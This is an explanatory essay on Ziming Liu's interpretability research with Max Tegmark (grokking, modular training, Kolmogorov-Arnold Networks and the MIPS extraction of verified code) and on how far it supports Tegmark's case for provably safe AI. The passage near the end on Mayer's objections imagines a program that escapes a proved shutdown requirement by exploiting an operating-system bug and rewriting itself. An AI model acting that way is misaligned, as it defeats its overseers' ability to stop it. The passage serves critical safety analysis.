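# Ziming Liu's work with Max Tegmark and its place in Tegmark's case for provably safe AI

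## How Liu came to work with Tegmark, and what Tegmark wanted from the work

Ziming Liu is a physicist who studies artificial intelligence (AI). He took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who moved into AI research and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Tegmark holds that people should understand powerful AI systems and then prove them safe before running them. Liu's papers, many of them written with Tegmark, have a narrower focus. They study how neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, learn what they do, and how to build networks that a person can read. Tegmark has used one joint demonstration in talks and policy arguments, in which the researchers turned a trained network into ordinary code and proved the code correct. The quality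 of Liu's papers, including that demonstration, doesn't settle how much they support Tegmark's conclusions.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, sit in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Training sets the weights. They start at random, and a computer runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nobody writes down the method that the network ends up using. It is spread across the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. Researchers call such systems black boxes because anyone with access can look up every weight, but the weights alone don't show how the network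 works.

### Liu's route to MIT

According to his CV, *Ziming resume*, Liu studied physics at Peking University from 2016 to 2020, spent about half a year at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and started at MIT in February 2021. He explained why he combined physics and AI in *AI + Science*, a 2025 interview with AIVO, the umbrella organisation for the US government's AI research institutes. As an undergraduate, he thought he was not smart enough for theoretical physics and too clumsy for experiments, which left computing. In 2017 he saw realistic pictures made by an early image-generating network and thought he could do that kind of work. He did not want to give up physics, so he looked for work that combined the two fields. Few doctoral programmes wanted a student with that interest, and five of the six he applied to turned him down.

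Liu said MIT accepted him because of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2020 as one of its first AI institutes. "Fundamental interactions" are the basic forces of nature. MIT leads the institute with Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts as partners, and Boston University had joined by 2026. Its director, Jesse Thaler, described the relationship between AI and physics as a "two-way street" in MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* (2026). In one direction, machine learning helps physicists, for instance by sifting Large Hadron Collider collision data as they arrive. In the other, physicists build what they know about the world into neural networks. For example, rotating an apparatus does not change the physical laws it obeys, and a network with this symmetry built in has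 less to learn from data. The foundation renewed the institute for five more years in June 2026 and raised its annual funding from $4 million to $4.98 million.

Liu and Tegmark both belonged to IAIFI, which lists Liu as a junior investigator, later an alumnus, and Tegmark as a senior investigator. At IAIFI events, Liu met several of his co-authors on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks, the network design that became his best-known work. The institute's stated goals are research across physics and AI, training, and building a community, and do not include AI safety.

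MIT's record of Liu's thesis is dated September 2025. He is now an assistant professor in the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the university's *Ziming LIU*.

### From AI for physics to AI safety

Liu first worked with Tegmark on AI for physics. Their program AI Poincaré (2021) used recordings of a system's motion to find quantities that stay constant, such as energy, without being given the equations of motion. A later program started from the equations. Liu reports on his website that it found 14 conserved quantities in a fluid-mechanics problem where specialists had known 12, and three in an atmospheric chemistry problem where they had known two. In this kind of work, physicists want a formula as well as good predictions.

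In a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, Liu said that Tegmark had decided to move the group's focus entirely to AI safety, and specifically to mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts, whereas ordinary testing checks only its answers. Liu gave a physicist's reason for the move, that one must "first fully understand something so that we can fully control it", and said that AI under full control would not harm people.

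This is shaky as a general rule. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. They learned to control the engines largely by trial and error, and some boilers exploded in the process. The rule looks stronger for the kind of system Tegmark worries about, one so capable that nobody could recover from its first serious failure.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, also asked whether the tension between the United States and China affected Liu personally. Liu said he agreed with Tegmark that extinction risk threatens everyone, that no one survives it without cooperation, and that the shared danger could therefore bring the two countries together on AI safety. His answer was brief, and Labenz raised the subject only in the last few minutes of an interview of almost two hours, most of which dealt with how to train networks whose parts a person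 can tell apart.

Two years later, Liu told AIVO that he and Tegmark had switched fields because they felt there were "many more things to be done in AI than in physics". He did not mention safety. The two reasons are compatible, but in the later account Liu sounds drawn to AI at least as much by its open questions as by its dangers.

Liu's other recent writing fits the later account better. He comes closest to Tegmark's concern in the abstract of his thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science* (2025), where he asks how people can trust systems they do not understand and hopes that science will lead AI out of its "era of alchemy". Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group* lists the group's aims as human-like abilities for AI, a scientific theory of AI, and AI tools for science; safety is not among them. In a December 2025 essay, *Achieving AGI Intelligently*,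 Liu looks for a more efficient route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He objects that the present method, training ever larger models on ever more data, is wasteful, and he expects it to run short of energy and data. On this record, the evidence that Liu publicly supports Tegmark's view of the risk comes mainly from the 2023 interview, and it would be a mistake to read his technical papers as contributions to his adviser's campaign.

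### Intelligible intelligence

Tegmark was interested in the problem before Liu arrived. In 2018 he gave a plenary talk called "Intelligible Intelligence" at a large AI conference, and in July of that year he began a two-year project of the same name with money from a charity. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence* describes the core of the project as an algorithm to turn inscrutable neural networks into the simplest possible traditional computer code, which people could read or software verification tools could analyse. One suggested use was on programs that recommend probation decisions or compute "risk scores" for defendants. The switch Liu described was therefore a change in what the group spent its time on, since Tegmark had set out the aim some years before.

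Tegmark may never have seen the physics work as separate from AI safety. When the Future of Life Institute asked him for research interests relevant to "AI existential safety", he listed automatic discovery of symbolic formulas, invariants and hidden symmetries among them, as recorded in the institute's *Max Tegmark*. He named no papers, but the descriptions match work that he and Liu published in physics journals in 2021 and 2022, which Liu classifies as AI for physics.

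To see why Tegmark wants code, it helps to know what one can do with code and cannot easily do with a network. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, it has two parts:

1. No number in the output is larger than the one after it.
2. The output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appeared there.

Both parts are necessary. Without the second, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

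Testing can show that a sorting program works on the lists somebody tried, but ten 32-bit numbers can form more than 10⁹⁶ lists, too many to try them all. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that the program meets its specification on every input. A proof checker, itself a program, then confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Checkers can be very small. *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 manifesto by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, cites one that takes up 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. A person can accept a proof from an AI system they have no reason to trust, provided that the system did not also write the checker.

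Tegmark's position rests on this asymmetry. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would trust a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, only if he could prove it beneficial, because however clever it is "it can't do the impossible". The argument holds for whatever property has been proved. If a program provably never returns an unsorted list, even a superintelligence can't make it return one. But "beneficial" is much harder to specify than "sorted", and the proof guarantees only what the specification states.

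Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of language models are too messy to prove things about directly, so they propose using neural networks for learning and conventional code for running. Networks learn well because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error, which means a computer can always work out which way to adjust the weight. Changing one character of an ordinary program may break it altogether, which leaves a blind search through an enormous number of possible programs. But once training has found a good method, they argue, the network is no longer needed, and conventional code that carries out the same method could run about as fast or faster. Mechanistic interpretability would be used to extract the method from the weights.

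Tegmark's plan assumes that there is a method compact enough to read out. Sorting has one, but nobody knows a short program for recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter, and possibly none exists. Writing about efficiency in *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, Liu separates "physics-like" tasks, which compress into formulas, from "chemistry-like" tasks, which compress only partly, and "biology-like" tasks, which hardly compress at all. Tegmark's plan looks most promising for the physics-like tasks, which are also the ones he and Liu began with. It is still unclear how much of what a language model does is physics-like.

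### Diagnose, improve, guarantee

Tegmark's research group at MIT, the Tegmark AI Safety Group, listed three goals for interpretability in order of increasing ambition: to diagnose trustworthiness, to improve it and to guarantee it. A network that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the kind of system in Tegmark's 2018 project, can illustrate the difference. Its users might want only that, if two people's files differ only in their number of past convictions, the one with fewer never gets the higher score.

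To diagnose a fault, a researcher only has to find one place where the network goes wrong, such as a group of units that counts a conviction in the wrong direction for some defendants. That finding is reason enough to stop relying on the network's scores, even if the researcher doesn't understand the rest of the network. Finding no fault proves little, because there may be one in a part that nobody examined.

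To improve the network, the researcher has to know that those units cause the bad scores, rather than just being active when they occur, and that changing the units won't make something else worse. But the improvement can be partial, and the work has succeeded if reversed scores fall from one pair of files in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

To give a guarantee, the researcher must show that no pair of files, including pairs that no court has ever seen, gets its scores the wrong way round. An explanation that accounts for 99 per cent of the network's behaviour would be excellent for diagnosis, but it would not prove the guarantee, because a violation may lie in the remaining one per cent. Someone must also write the rule about convictions as a formal specification and then prove that the program meets it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore consider the third goal reached when interpretability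 tools can convert what a black-box network has learned into verified code.

In 2023 Liu and Tegmark were optimistic, writing that mechanistic interpretability had made more fundamental progress in one year than traditional neuroscience had in its whole history. Liu has since been far more cautious about the wider science of how AI works. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (December 2025) he compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded where the planets were before Kepler and Newton found the laws behind their motion, and he calls even the field's recording of what it observes "extremely primitive". AI developers have skipped the step of understanding, he writes, and have run up a "cognitive debt" that someone will have to repay. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, because researchers can observe every weight in a network and know exactly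 how training changes it. But in *What's the difference* (January 2026) he admits that he still has "no clue" how to find simple, useful explanations that connect the small parts of a network to its large-scale behaviour.

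## What Liu's papers showed about making networks understandable

Liu and his co-authors had already explained how the parts of very small networks produce the behaviour of the whole. Most of these networks did a single job, such as adding two whole numbers below 60. Arithmetic suits this research because people know every right answer and several ways of reaching it, so they can check whether they have interpreted a network correctly.

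### Grokking

A network can get all its training examples right by memorising them and still fail on new ones. In early 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described training networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. The networks soon reproduced the entries they were given, but did badly on the missing ones for a long time before getting those right too. This delayed success is called grokking.

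In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) traced the success to how a network represents numbers. Their simplest network assigns each number a point, adds the points for the two inputs coordinate by coordinate, and passes the result to a decoder, which outputs the total. The points start in random places, and the network has no built-in information that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Training moves the points and adjusts the decoder at the same time.

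E₁ is the point that stands for 1, E₂ is the point that stands for 2, and so on. If 1+4 and 2+3 are both training examples, the decoder must output 5 for both E₁ + E₄ and E₂ + E₃. The theory assumes an ideal decoder that never gives the same output for two different points, so E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃. A real decoder could instead memorise two separate points for 5.

This helps when 2+3 is missing from the training examples, because other sums can force the same equation. Suppose the network trains on 0+4 and 1+3, which both make 4. Then the step from E₃ to E₄ must equal the step from E₀ to E₁. If it also trains on 0+2 and 1+1, the step from E₁ to E₂ must equal the step from E₀ to E₁ as well. The step from E₃ to E₄ therefore equals the step from E₁ to E₂, so E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃. A network that has learned 1+4=5 will then answer 2+3 correctly too.

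With enough such equations, the points have to lie evenly spaced on a straight line. For the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 possible sums are enough. (The paper counts eight, but lists 2+4 twice.) For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that the line would become likely once the training set held about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums, and trained networks showed a threshold in the same place. More data also shortened the wait, as the theory predicted, though the predicted times matched the real ones only roughly.

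Whether there is a wait at all depends on the training settings. Liu and his co-authors sorted their runs into four phases, giving each run 100,000 steps to pass 90 per cent accuracy:

| Phase | Passes 90% on training sums | Passes 90% on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
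| Confusion | No | No |

A decoder that learns much faster than the points move will memorise the sums before the points line up. When the researchers varied the settings, grokking appeared between the settings that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, which suggests that it comes from badly chosen settings. They also eliminated the delay in a transformer, the design behind large language models, by using dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training.

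Later that year, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gave a broader explanation based on the overall size of a network's weights. With large weights, a network can fit its training examples in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. With very small weights, it can't fit the training examples at all. Networks do well on new examples when the size of their weights is in a band between the two. A network that starts above the band quickly fits its training examples, and then the training error no longer pushes its weights to shrink. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, slowly brings the network down into the band. The theory predicts that halving the decay doubles the time this takes, and it did over a wide range of settings.

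The researchers then used the theory to produce grokking on purpose. They took a standard task, recognising handwritten digits, cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and made the starting weights unusually large. The network fitted its training images quickly but improved on new ones much later. When they held the weights at a small fixed size in a transformer that learned arithmetic, the delay almost disappeared. They saw no clear grokking in large language models.

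*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) called the mechanism plausible but the band, which *Omnigrok* pictures as a spherical shell, too strict a requirement. It added that if grokking occurred in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that needs no neural network, no existing theory could explain it. Theorists are still trying to explain grokking, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) again gives weight decay a central role.

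This work mainly serves diagnosis, one of Tegmark's three goals. Seeing how the points are arranged helps someone tell whether a network has found a rule or memorised a table. In the simplest networks, Liu and his co-authors calculated accuracy from the positions of the points, and the results agreed well with the accuracy they measured. They warned that their measure of order breaks down when each point has many coordinates. The points may line up perfectly in one direction and be disordered in all the others, and the network will still work if its decoder ignores the disordered directions. This limitation matters for language models, which use points with thousands of coordinates.

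### Modular training

In 2023 Liu turned from explaining ordinary networks to training networks that would be easier to explain. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which borrows a constraint from biology. A long connection between two brain cells uses energy, takes up space and delays the signal. In an artificial network, distance normally has no effect, so training does nothing to keep units that work together close to each other.

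BIMT gives every unit a position on a flat sheet and adds a charge for wiring to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum over all connections of length × |weight|)

The full formula includes a similar, smaller penalty for the constant that each unit adds to its total. The number λ sets how much the wiring penalty counts relative to accuracy. A connection keeps a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for its length, and the rest shrink until they are invisible in a diagram of the network.

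Small adjustments can leave a useful unit stuck on the wrong side of the sheet, because gradually moving its function to a better-placed unit would raise the loss along the way. BIMT therefore also swaps units. Every 200 steps in most of the experiments, it takes the units with the heaviest connections, tries swapping each with the others in its layer, and keeps whichever swap shortens the wiring most. Swapped units keep their connections, so the network computes the same function as before.

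The most surprising result came from addition modulo 59, in which the count returns to 0 after 58. The trained network's diagram had separated into three tree-shaped modules. Two of them arranged the 59 numbers in a circle and the third in a bow tie. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, so none was redundant. Liu and his co-authors concluded that the modules work like voters, with the others outweighing each one's errors.

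Earlier researchers had needed statistical processing to find such circles, but here they were visible in the raw numbers. The diagram alone did not show how the modules worked together, so the researchers removed modules to find out. Randomly changing the starting weights by about one part in a million left the modules mostly in place but led to quite different connections in the last layers.

Making the networks easier to understand usually reduced their accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. On one mathematical formula, the error grew tenfold but remained low.

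Transformers were harder to interpret, even with BIMT. The researchers tried it on a tiny two-layer transformer, which received one example of a number multiplied by a hidden factor and had to multiply a new number by the same factor. The diagram showed which units were active, but no single unit held the hidden factor. Pairs of units encoded it jointly, so a reader could not read it directly off the diagram. If this happens with one hidden number, a language model will be far harder to read, and the paper leaves open whether BIMT works at that scale.

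BIMT fits the goal of improving trustworthiness, since a developer could train a readable network instead of an opaque one and then repair the module at fault. In one of the smallest cases, a network that learned to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points ended up with six working hidden units, and the researchers wrote out the whole network as one formula, which a mathematician can prove things about.

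### The Clock and the Pizza

Work on modular addition also showed how easily a researcher can misread a network. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that one transformer placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, much as people do with a clock. For example, 10 o'clock plus three hours is 300° plus 90°. That makes 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles this way, the network has to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input counts.

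In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network with its attention fixed, so that it could not easily multiply. It still arranged the numbers in a circle and got every sum right, but it used a different method, taking the midpoint between the two input points. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices like a pizza, and the network only has to find which slice the midpoint is in.

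The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it doesn't distinguish the two sums, even though their totals differ. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

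Both networks scored 100 per cent and showed circles on the usual checks, so Zhong and his co-authors needed new measures to tell the two methods apart. One compares how the output responds to a small change in each input. The responses were 99 per cent alike in the Pizza network and 33 per cent alike in the Clock network. Another tests whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as it does for the Pizza. They also fitted both formulas to the outputs of the Pizza network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought it a decent first approximation, even though the network wasn't using that method.

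As the researchers increased attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels of attention. Many networks used neither method, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had any circles. For those with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional loops, and the paper did not study how these networks add, leaving that to later work.

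An explanation of how a network works therefore applies only to the trained network that was studied. Someone who retrains it or makes it wider has to check again. This makes diagnosis harder, because a familiar pattern inside a network is weak evidence that it uses a familiar method, although the paper's measures make misreadings easier to catch. It matters less for a guarantee based on code extraction, because the proof is about the extracted program, which may use either method as long as it adds correctly. But someone still has to extract the program, and most of these networks added in ways that nobody had yet explained.

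### Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks

Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) change the parts from which a network is built. In the standard design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), connections carry weights and units apply a fixed function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed putting a separate function on every connection and leaving the units nothing to do but add. If a layer has the values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then unit j in the next layer has the value

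φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

where each φ is a function of one variable. Training shapes each φ as a spline, a smooth curve assembled from short polynomial pieces. A person can plot any one of these curves and look at it.

The name comes from a theorem of the 1950s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built out of addition and functions of one variable. With two variables it takes the form

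f(x, y) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x) + φ₁₂(y)) + … + Φ₅(φ₅₁(x) + φ₅₂(y))

and with n variables it needs 2n+1 of the outer functions Φ. Machine-learning researchers had mostly written the theorem off, because the functions it promises can be so jagged that no network could learn them. The KAN paper allows more layers than the theorem's two and bets that most functions in science are smooth and built in a few simple steps. It compares this to the habits of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than worst cases. For making discoveries that is a sensible bet, but a safety guarantee has to cover the worst case too.

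The paper proves that if this assumption holds, the error shrinks quickly as the splines get finer. With the usual cubic splines, doubling the number of pieces divides the bound on the error by 16, however many inputs there are. But the bound also contains a constant that may grow with the number of inputs, which the paper left for later study. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the result as a useful link between classical approximation theory and modern deep learning.

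Some trained KANs are easy to read. One trained to multiply ended up with straight lines and parabolas, because it used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Another learned Einstein's rule for combining two velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). The researchers had worked out a five-layer KAN for this rule by hand, but training and pruning produced one with two layers. In hindsight, they recognised the physicists' trick of converting each velocity to a quantity called rapidity, adding the two, and converting back. Someone who had never heard of rapidity might have discovered it from the curves. However, the researchers warn that such compact solutions can also be harder for people to interpret.

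Liu and his colleagues tested KANs on a research problem from knot theory that Google DeepMind had studied in 2021. The task is to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that mathematicians use to classify knots, from 17 of its other properties. DeepMind's MLP had about 300,000 adjustable numbers and was right 78 per cent of the time. A KAN with about 200 was right 81.6 per cent of the time, and its diagram showed which few properties mattered. The difference in size overstates the KAN's advantage, because DeepMind had no particular reason to keep its network small, but a mathematician can inspect a network of 200 numbers.

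The stated aim was to help scientists, and the follow-up, *KAN 2.0* (2024), made that aim more explicit. It added a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN, so a scientist can start from existing theory and correct it through training. It also added units that multiply, so the network no longer has to build products out of squares. Neither paper's abstract mentions AI safety.

The original paper's claims about accuracy were more mixed than its reputation suggests. On one differential equation, a KAN was 100 times more accurate than an MLP with 100 times as many parameters. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two were about equally accurate. KANs were typically ten times slower to train, and the researchers conceded that tests whose answers are neat formulas may be unfair to MLPs.

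Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, then compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters and with equal computation. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets and on all eight image datasets. KANs did better on seven of eight formulas at equal size, but the two were roughly even at equal computation. MLPs given spline functions matched or beat KANs on every formula, so the advantage seems to come more from the splines than from the theorem. Their results on forgetting also contradicted the original paper, in which a KAN learned five bumps on a curve one after another and kept them all. When Yu and his co-authors trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits in turn, the KANs ended up with zero accuracy on the first two groups, while the MLPs still got at least half of each right.

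Results since then are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on nine of 12 datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but consistently better, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), a physics study from November, offers a likely reason for the disagreement. Its KAN clearly beat an MLP with default settings, but the lead almost vanished once the researchers tuned the MLP. They still recommend KANs as the safer default on their problem because KANs do more with few parameters. Given the same running time, however, KANs did not succeed more often than MLPs.

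KANs have therefore become a niche tool, used mainly in science. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews uses such as forecasting satellite traffic and predicting how sand deforms under load, and cosmologists have used the multiplying units, as in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026). For Tegmark's purposes, accuracy matters less than whether people can read the result, which Yu and his co-authors did not test. A small KAN that reduces to a formula would serve the goal of improvement and might even support a guarantee. But Liu and his co-authors claimed readability only for small scientific problems, and a KAN with a million curves would be far harder to study than one with a dozen.

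## How a trained network was turned into code that could be proved correct

By the end of 2023 Liu and Tegmark had gone beyond readable diagrams and formulas. They had extracted a program from a network trained to add binary numbers and proved something about the program. Tegmark (2023) presented the result as a "toy example" made with Liu in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. In February 2024, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) described the full method, a system called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). Liu was one of four equal first contributors, with Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and Vedang Lad. According to the journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the idea was Tegmark's alone, while Liu shared in the software, experiments, writing and supervision.

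### From network to Python

The method uses recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time and keep a running memory, the hidden state. The hidden state is a list of numbers, and at each step the network calculates

new hidden state = f(old hidden state, new input)

output = g(new hidden state)

where f and g are small networks of the standard kind. To add two binary numbers, the network works through the columns from right to left, as a child does on paper. Each input is a pair of bits (0s or 1s), and each output is one bit of the answer.

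MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, since a small network leaves less to interpret. It trains five copies of a tiny design from different random starting weights. If none of them gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right, it tries a larger design. Once it finds a design that works, it tries smaller ones to find the smallest that also works. For binary addition, a hidden state of two numbers was enough.

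Even in a network this small, the weights look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, rotating or stretching the coordinates of the hidden state changes none of the outputs if the other weights are adjusted to compensate. Training arrives at one of these sets by chance. MIPS therefore converts the network to a standard form, in which the parts of the hidden state interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. The researchers show two working programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list. One is hard to understand because its variables start at values such as 198 and 483 and change by formulas such as −b + c + 190. The other simply stores the last five numbers and adds them. Sometimes MIPS succeeded only because it had simplified the weights.

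The next step is to find out what the hidden state stores. Liu had found in his work on grokking that networks that learn arithmetic tend to arrange their representations neatly. When the researchers plotted 10,000 hidden states from the addition network, the points fell into four tight clusters, even though a hidden state could take any values. Four clusters can encode two bits, which here were the output and the carry. The network needs the carry for the next column, and it has to store the output bit because g's only input is the hidden state.

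The sum 3 + 3 passes through all four clusters. In binary, 3 is 0011.

| Column | Input bits | Carry coming in | Total | Cluster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | output 0, carry 1 |
| Twos | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | output 1, carry 1 |
| Fours | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | output 1, carry 0 |
| Eights | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | output 0, carry 0 |

The output bits, read from the bottom up, are 0110, which is 6. The first two columns have the same input bits but different outputs, because the network has a carry in its memory when it processes the second.

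MIPS has no information about which cluster stands for which pair of bits, so it tries all 24 ways of labelling the four clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For tasks with larger whole numbers, it looks for a common spacing between the hidden states instead. If they lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the points can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

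With the clusters labelled, f becomes a lookup table. The addition table has 16 entries, one for each combination of four clusters and four pairs of input bits. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For addition it found these:

- The new output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two inputs and the old carry) are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

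It puts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop. The result is the ripple-carry adder, a textbook method that nobody had given the network.

### The 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers, and it produced a perfect program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

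The comparison is outdated, since GPT-4 Turbo dates from the winter of 2023–24. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo was given one example list with its answers and three attempts, while each network trained on more than 40 million examples. The researchers wrote that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, because language models can write many kinds of program that MIPS can't. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not.

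The success rate of about half covers only tasks that the networks learned perfectly, because the researchers left out the rest. Many of the successes are closely related tasks, including six that sum the last two to seven numbers and five that return the number from one to five places back. Small changes to a task could also make the method fail. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but in none of bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, even though the networks had learned all of these tasks.

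The researchers identified two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states were slightly noisy, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. The formula search then failed, although a person could often still see the intended rule. Other networks stored a continuously varying quantity, which MIPS can't turn into bits or whole numbers, as happened when the task was to find the most frequent number in a list.

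Some of the successful programs are also odd to read. The program that repeats the current number subtracts it from 99 and then subtracts the result from 99. For the AND of two bits, which a programmer would write in three words, MIPS produced a formula with six separate cases. This oddness doesn't stop a proof checker from verifying the programs, but it might make the network harder for a person to understand.

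### The proof

Michaud and colleagues printed the full proof in an appendix, and it is also in the journal version and Tegmark's talks. They translated the Python program by hand into Dafny, a programming language in which a programmer states what the code must do and software tries to prove that it does. They also wrote by hand the intermediate statements that the software needed, and noted that all this work should ideally be automatic.

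To prove something about a loop, one usually needs a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every pass. In this proof, the statement is that every output bit so far is right and that the carry has the correct value for the next column. The reason it stays true fits in one equation, where s and t are the two input bits:

s + t + old carry = output bit + 2 × new carry

A carry counts double because the next column is worth twice as much. The digit written in each column, plus twice the carry out of it, therefore equals that column's total.

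The specification requires the program's answer to equal that of Dafny's built-in addition of ten-bit numbers. The printed proof requires both inputs to be exactly ten bits long, so it covers only numbers from 0 to 1,023. Yet Tegmark told his audience that the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever", and Michaud and colleagues wrote that the program adds any binary numbers. Dafny's ten-bit addition also discards a carry out of the last column, and so does the program. For 600 + 600, both give 176, which is 1,200 minus 1,024. Nearly half of all possible pairs overflow.

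A laptop could test all 1,048,576 such pairs in seconds, so in this case the proof established nothing that testing couldn't. A more general proof, covering infinitely many sums, would not be hard to write, because the equation holds for any number of columns. The loop would have to run to the end of an input of any length, and the specification would have to use ordinary whole numbers.

Even a general proof would apply only to the extracted program. The evidence that the network does the same thing comes from tests on examples. The lack of a proof about the network matters a great deal if the program captures only part of what the network does and the network has to stay in use. It doesn't matter if people discard the network and run the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. They would still have to trust the translation from Python to Dafny, but that is easy to check for a dozen lines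 of code.

Faithful extraction keeps a network's errors, so trying to prove the extracted program correct can reveal mistakes that tests missed. If the network had learned a faulty rule for carrying, the program would have the same fault and the proof would fail.

### Mayer's objections

Two months before the MIPS paper, Mayer (2023) criticised the plan as Tegmark had presented it in a TED talk. In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, he asked, among other things, how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already having a correct definition of addition. The published proof supports his point, because its specification uses Dafny's own plus operator, and anyone who could write that specification did not need the network.

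Mayer conceded that it is usually easier to state what counts as a right answer than to say how to find one. For example, the two-part specification for sorting is far shorter than most fast sorting programs. Addition is therefore a weak test of the plan, and a task with a short specification and a difficult solution would have been more convincing.

Mayer's objection about the physical world is more serious. One can specify a chess program completely because chess has exact rules, but he asked how anyone would formally write down that humans should not be killed, or even define a human. MIPS does not help with this problem, because it produces programs and people still have to supply the specification.

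Mayer also pointed out that a proof doesn't cover anything its author did not model. He imagined a program proved to shut itself down within a day. On a real computer, it might exploit a bug in the operating system, rewrite itself and keep running. The Dafny proof likewise assumes that the machine carries out every instruction as the language defines it. That assumption is safe for an adder, but a hostile and very capable program would have good reason to look for ways to violate it.

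He also thought that interpretability was far behind what AI models could do, and that readable algorithms from advanced systems would help people build stronger ones. He still supported some work on the plan, as long as the researchers continued in secret once it really started to work.

### Larger networks

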